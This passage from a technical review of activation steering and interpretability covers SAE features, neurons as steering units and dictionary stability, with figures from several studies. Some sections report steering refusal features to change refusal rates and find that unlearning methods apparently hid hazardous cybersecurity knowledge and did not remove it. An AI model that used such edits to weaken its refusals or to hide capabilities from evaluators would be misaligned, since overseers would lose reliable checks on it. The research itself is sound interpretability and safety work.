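The fit favours directions that affect the target without much other damage, although this formula does not explicitly require the vector to leave other features alone. The preference comes from the measurements, for which Chalnev and colleagues scaled each vector so that it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbed many features reached this limit at a low strength, so it had less effect on its target. The team also tried to solve for the desired changes directly with a pseudoinverse, the standard tool for such equations, but this worked much worse, with an average score of 0.120 instead of 0.360.

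The scores come from a language model that rated texts for the intended topic and for coherence. Chalnev and colleagues multiplied the two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the best result over all strengths for each of nine topics.

| Model | SAE feature | Difference in means | SAE-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

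The advantage was largest for London in the 2B model, where the targeted vector scored 0.538 and the ordinary feature scored 0.006. In the 9B model, difference-in-means did clearly better on three topics and slightly better on a fourth. Targeting does not remove the upper limit on strength. The best strength was about 100, and above 160 the London texts were all about fashion and art exhibitions.

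With the targeted vectors, the 2B model's coherence rose from 0.64 to about 0.71 before it fell. Chalnev and colleagues trace this rise to the subtracted term, which also filled the text with proper nouns. They suspect the judge may have liked the names. They tested 32-token texts from base models but no exams, so it is unknown whether targeting would have prevented losses like those in Phi-3 Mini. The measurements also take a lot of computation. Testing each of the 16,384 features in the dictionary with 896 texts requires about 14.7 million texts.

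### Predicting trouble before steering

An approach that takes less compute is to screen features with the statistics Duan used to predict side effects, such as the overlap between decoder directions. Duan calls a feature unstable if it pushes the output scores in different directions in different contexts. A feature has high collateral spread if it changes many features in a later layer relative to its effect on the output.

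Duan trained a predictor on some features, used it to choose groups of 25 to 32 other features predicted to be clean or messy, and then steered with them on new text. The table gives the results for the clean group first, then the messy group.

| Model | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral spread (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | no clear difference |
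| Gemma 2 2B | no clear difference | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no clear difference | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The predictions helped in every model, but they helped with both problems only in GPT-2. In Gemma, the improvement was tiny. Duan added just one unit of each direction, at the last token, while people often use much stronger edits at every token. In GPT-2, the reduction in collateral spread was already weaker at two units. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary of 32,000 features with one of 128,000, the statistics still predicted side effects but became less reliable for choosing features.

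Khan and colleagues found that the link between how crowded a refusal feature is and how much strength it needs varies with depth. They measured crowding both by a feature's average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours and by its similarity to the nearest one. Negative correlations mean that more crowded features tend to need less strength. The table leaves out features that never reached the target of a 10-point rise in refusals.

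| Model | Depth | Correlation, 50 nearest | Correlation, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85% | −0.512 | −0.425 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | −0.125 | −0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | −0.220 | −0.163 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the relationship weakens near the output, which is true of the deepest layer they tested in each Gemma model. But in the 2B model, the relationship was stronger at 85% depth than at 77%. In Llama, which layer has the stronger relationship depends on which of the two measures is used. The deepest layers were also harder to test. At 92% depth in the 2B model, the edits broke the text, and at 86% in the 9B model, 46 of 100 features did not reach the target at any strength tried.

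Crowding can help decide which features to try first, but it is a poor predictor of the strength each one needs. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, crowding correctly predicted which of two features, one easy and one hard, was the easier about 82% of the time, but models fitted to predict the strength needed explained almost none of the variation.

Steering with crowded features may cause more side effects. In Duan's tests on GPT-2 small, more crowded features also tended to disturb more features in a later layer (rank correlation 0.466). Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unknown whether the refusal features that needed the least strength also disturbed the most features.

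## Are dictionary features the right units to edit?

Side effects would be easier to predict if each dictionary feature were a working part of the model and had the same function at every steering strength. Researchers disagree about whether features meet this description. In late 2026 the dispute widened from how to train better dictionaries to whether anyone needs a dictionary at all.

### Dictionaries that disagree

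A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. If a model had a definite set of features and training found them, the seed would make no difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the model and data the same. With 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. Features also varied with the seed at several layers of three models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, the type used in *Qwen-Scope*, depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did, even at equal sparsity.

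A feature that steers well will keep doing so whatever another seed would have produced, because its decoder direction is fixed once training ends. But the differences between seeds weaken claims about what the model contains. Someone who finds a secrecy feature can't conclude from it alone that the model contains a secrecy unit, because a second dictionary might divide the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

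The list of features also depends on dictionary size. The larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet split the concept of San Francisco into more features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Perhaps features have no natural size, and larger dictionaries would keep splitting concepts indefinitely.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They suppose that a model builds the vector for every text *x* from a fixed set of *M* atoms:

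$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom *i*, $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the atom is present, and no text contains more than *K* atoms. They prove that this is the only efficient description if the texts cover every combination of *K* atoms richly enough. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than *K* features per text. A dictionary with fewer than *M* features in total must use at least 2*K* for some texts.

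They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves space when both are present, but describing a tree alone now requires two words, one for the pair and another to subtract the sidewalk.

Real text surely doesn't cover every combination, and real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. A further theorem, the recovery principle, deals with small dictionaries. Let $p_i$ be the share of training texts that contain atom *i*, and number the atoms from most to least common. A dictionary with *m* features that fits the data nearly as well as possible must closely match atom *i* whenever

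$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. Only common atoms pass this test. A larger dictionary makes the sum smaller, so more atoms pass.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth atom is a hundred times rarer than the first, then quadrupling the dictionary's size only about doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to contain. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

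### Which features survive

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the vectors for 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For the Gemini model, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. For the other model, 69.4% did. Matching features by when they were active, instead of by their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common features were the most likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

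Dictionaries trained on different text collections, such as one built from Wikipedia data and one built without it, also shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and typically about 1%.

These figures don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Thirty percent of a 131,000-feature dictionary is about 39,000 features, many times more than a 4,096-feature dictionary contains. If common features are stable and rare ones depend on the seed, a very large dictionary will have many stable features, but they will be a small percentage of the total.

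More strangely, the theory predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting as the dictionary grows will return when the dictionary grows larger still. The table shows features for words that begin with "a" in two of the smaller Gemini dictionaries. Each percentage is the share of words with a given opening that activated the feature.

| Dictionary size | Main content of the direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
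|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab", with some "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap", with some "a" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as", with some "a" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the general "a" feature misses most of the words that a narrower feature covers. A "bridges" feature could miss suspension bridges in the same way, and clamping it to zero would then not suppress them. In much larger dictionaries, the general "a" feature regained its coverage. The loss of coverage also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mostly from too strict a limit on active features.

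Small dictionaries can also merge concepts that large ones separate. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate features for several of these. Steering with the merged feature would presumably push the model towards all four.

### What the theory leaves open for steering

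Even a feature that reliably detects the right texts may have an unsuitable direction. One hierarchy in the largest Gemini dictionary runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. Suppose that "potatoes" is present only when "food" is. Then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_f a_f + z_p a_p = (z_f + \lambda z_p)\,a_f + z_p\,(a_p - \lambda a_f)$$

where *f* stands for food and *p* for potatoes. The two sides describe the same vectors with the same number of features, and each feature is active on exactly the same texts. An SAE could therefore learn either version. But on the right-hand side, the direction for potatoes has some food subtracted from it, so adding that direction alone would push *away* from food.

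Peng and colleagues note that the directions aren't unique in such cases. For hierarchies, their theorem shows only that a large dictionary will detect both features, which is enough for classification but not for steering.

An embedding model also doesn't generate text, so these experiments can't show whether persistent features steer better than others. Grouping a chat model's features by how many seeds reproduce them, then steering with features from each group, could test this.

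### One vector for four tasks

The linear representation hypothesis implies two rules that people who steer models tend to rely on. Making a vector longer should give more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should give both concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both.

The experiments use gradient descent to train vectors that make example answers more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the model's usual predictions. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ so that adding $\alpha_1 v$, $\alpha_2 v$, $\alpha_3 v$ or $\alpha_4 v$ each steered the model towards a different task, such as writing answers with a negative sentiment, and towards that task alone. In the other experiment, $v_1$ and $v_2$ each steered towards a different task, but $v_1 + v_2$ steered towards an unrelated third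 task.

This is possible because later layers aren't linear, even though the edit is a simple addition. Tamkin and colleagues had already pointed out that a network could treat low, medium and high values along one direction as unrelated signals. A similar toy example works for sums. Take $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and let a later neuron compute

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$$

from a stream that otherwise holds zeros. The neuron gives 0 when either vector is added alone and 0.5 when both are. If it promotes a third subject and suppresses the other two, the sum will steer towards that third subject.

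The obvious objection to Hewitt's counterexamples is that the hypothesis of one meaning per vector covers only directions the model itself uses. An optimiser can exploit thousands of dimensions to find a vector with four effects. Hewitt doesn't accept that SAE directions or average activations are more natural than trained vectors, which often steer better, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

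That is a reasonable challenge to anyone defending the hypothesis as a theory, but it is less of a problem for someone choosing a feature, because no one selects decoder directions for having four separate effects. A vector built as a counterexample proves that exceptions exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are. Hewitt concedes that some directions may be truly linear and that linearity can be an interesting approximation in some contexts.

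The experiments therefore refute the general claim that a direction has one meaning at every strength. They don't contradict the many cases in which a dictionary feature steered as labelled within the tested range. But milder versions of both problems have also appeared in features that nobody optimised to cause them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests on Qwen included a disclaimer feature that reduced disclaimers when amplified, and three suppressions that did harm only when combined.

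Testing a feature at two strengths doesn't show that it's safe at the strengths in between, since Hewitt's vector triggers other tasks between its weakest and strongest settings.

### The case for going back to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed hopelessly mixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread much of the evidence for this. Cammarata had worked on the early studies that made superposition influential.

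The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron uses that combination, and that the model therefore wasn't storing a car feature there. Retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its architecture, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

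The essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. It finds that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Bricken and colleagues earlier found that the median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The difference comes partly from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay treats this change as ordinary generalisation, while a stricter reader might count two jobs. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

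According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. This is hard to reconcile with results from Claude 3 Sonnet, where most of the sampled features did not resemble any single neuron. However, those features came from the residual stream, not an MLP block.

### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examines the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

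AI agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The alternatives were random texts, which makes this test easier than distinguishing cats from "copycat". In two harder tests, simulating a neuron's activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron, and agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

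The sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether it holds across 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
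| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (37.9% fell to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the total number rose in every family. The 286,000 neurons, spread over 62 layers, average about 4,600 per layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at their one layer, although replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can do more damage than a 2.9% rise in loss. On this evidence, individual neurons may be interpretable, but a full explanation of how a model processes even one token would still involve a huge number of them.

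Goodfire's figure also left out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of the neurons have one main function.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because it has much more to compress, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, neurons would be sensible units of computation, but an edit to the stream would still overlap with other features, whether its direction came from an SAE or from a neuron.

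### Steering with a neuron's output

Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector is a column of the MLP's output matrix. A researcher can add it to the stream just like a decoder direction, without training a dictionary or using labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as units for steering and detection in open-weight models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and readouts from the J-lens, which estimates the words a vector promotes. The chosen neurons' vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than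 classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons compared better with trained methods at steering than at detecting. In AxBench, SAE features compared better at detecting than at steering, and choosing better detectors didn't improve steering. The selection method may explain much of this difference, because a J-lens readout can rule out neurons that respond to a concept without promoting it. Choosing SAE features by their effects also improved their scores, so a fair comparison would use the same selection procedure for neurons and SAE features.

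Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so mixed inputs may be less of a problem than they look. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", a word that its automated description doesn't mention. It does so when its activation is negative, so adding its output vector would steer the model away from "John".

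Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Feature directions drifted substantially in the crosscoder experiments, so if the neuron result holds up, neuron vectors may be easier to use outside the layer where they were found.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tested all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B rather than a selected set. It pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

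These edits are strong, with an added vector 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual-stream vector for the prompt. The library keeps the strongest setting that gave a coherent reply. At high strengths, about a third of replies changed when only the batch (the set of prompts processed together) changed. Clear personas were steadier, and 536 of 580 reappeared in three different batch layouts. Adding random vectors of the same length would be a useful comparison, because some of these personas may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything particular to the neuron.

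### True units and reliable handles

Whether a feature is one of the model's own parts matters a great deal for explaining the model, but a direction can be useful for control without being one, as long as someone knows what it does at the intended strength, on the intended kind of prompt, and alongside any other edits. Nobody claims that trained steering vectors are units of the model, yet they outperformed dictionary features at steering in AxBench.

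Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into a complete set of interpretable components, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. In December 2026, it was instead prioritising work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to urgent safety needs, so it doesn't settle whether such components exist.

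True units would still have advantages. Knowing how the model uses a unit could help predict what an edit will do in cases no one has tested. Units that belong to the model are also easier to share, because everyone with the same weights has the same neurons, while two teams with different SAEs may have no feature in common for a concept. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which gives some hope that a neuron chosen today will keep its effect after the model is updated. An SAE feature might also keep its effect, but each one would need checking.

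The distinction matters most when removing something from a model. Successful examples are enough to show that a direction adds a concept, but showing that a concept is gone requires knowing every way the model could represent it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.
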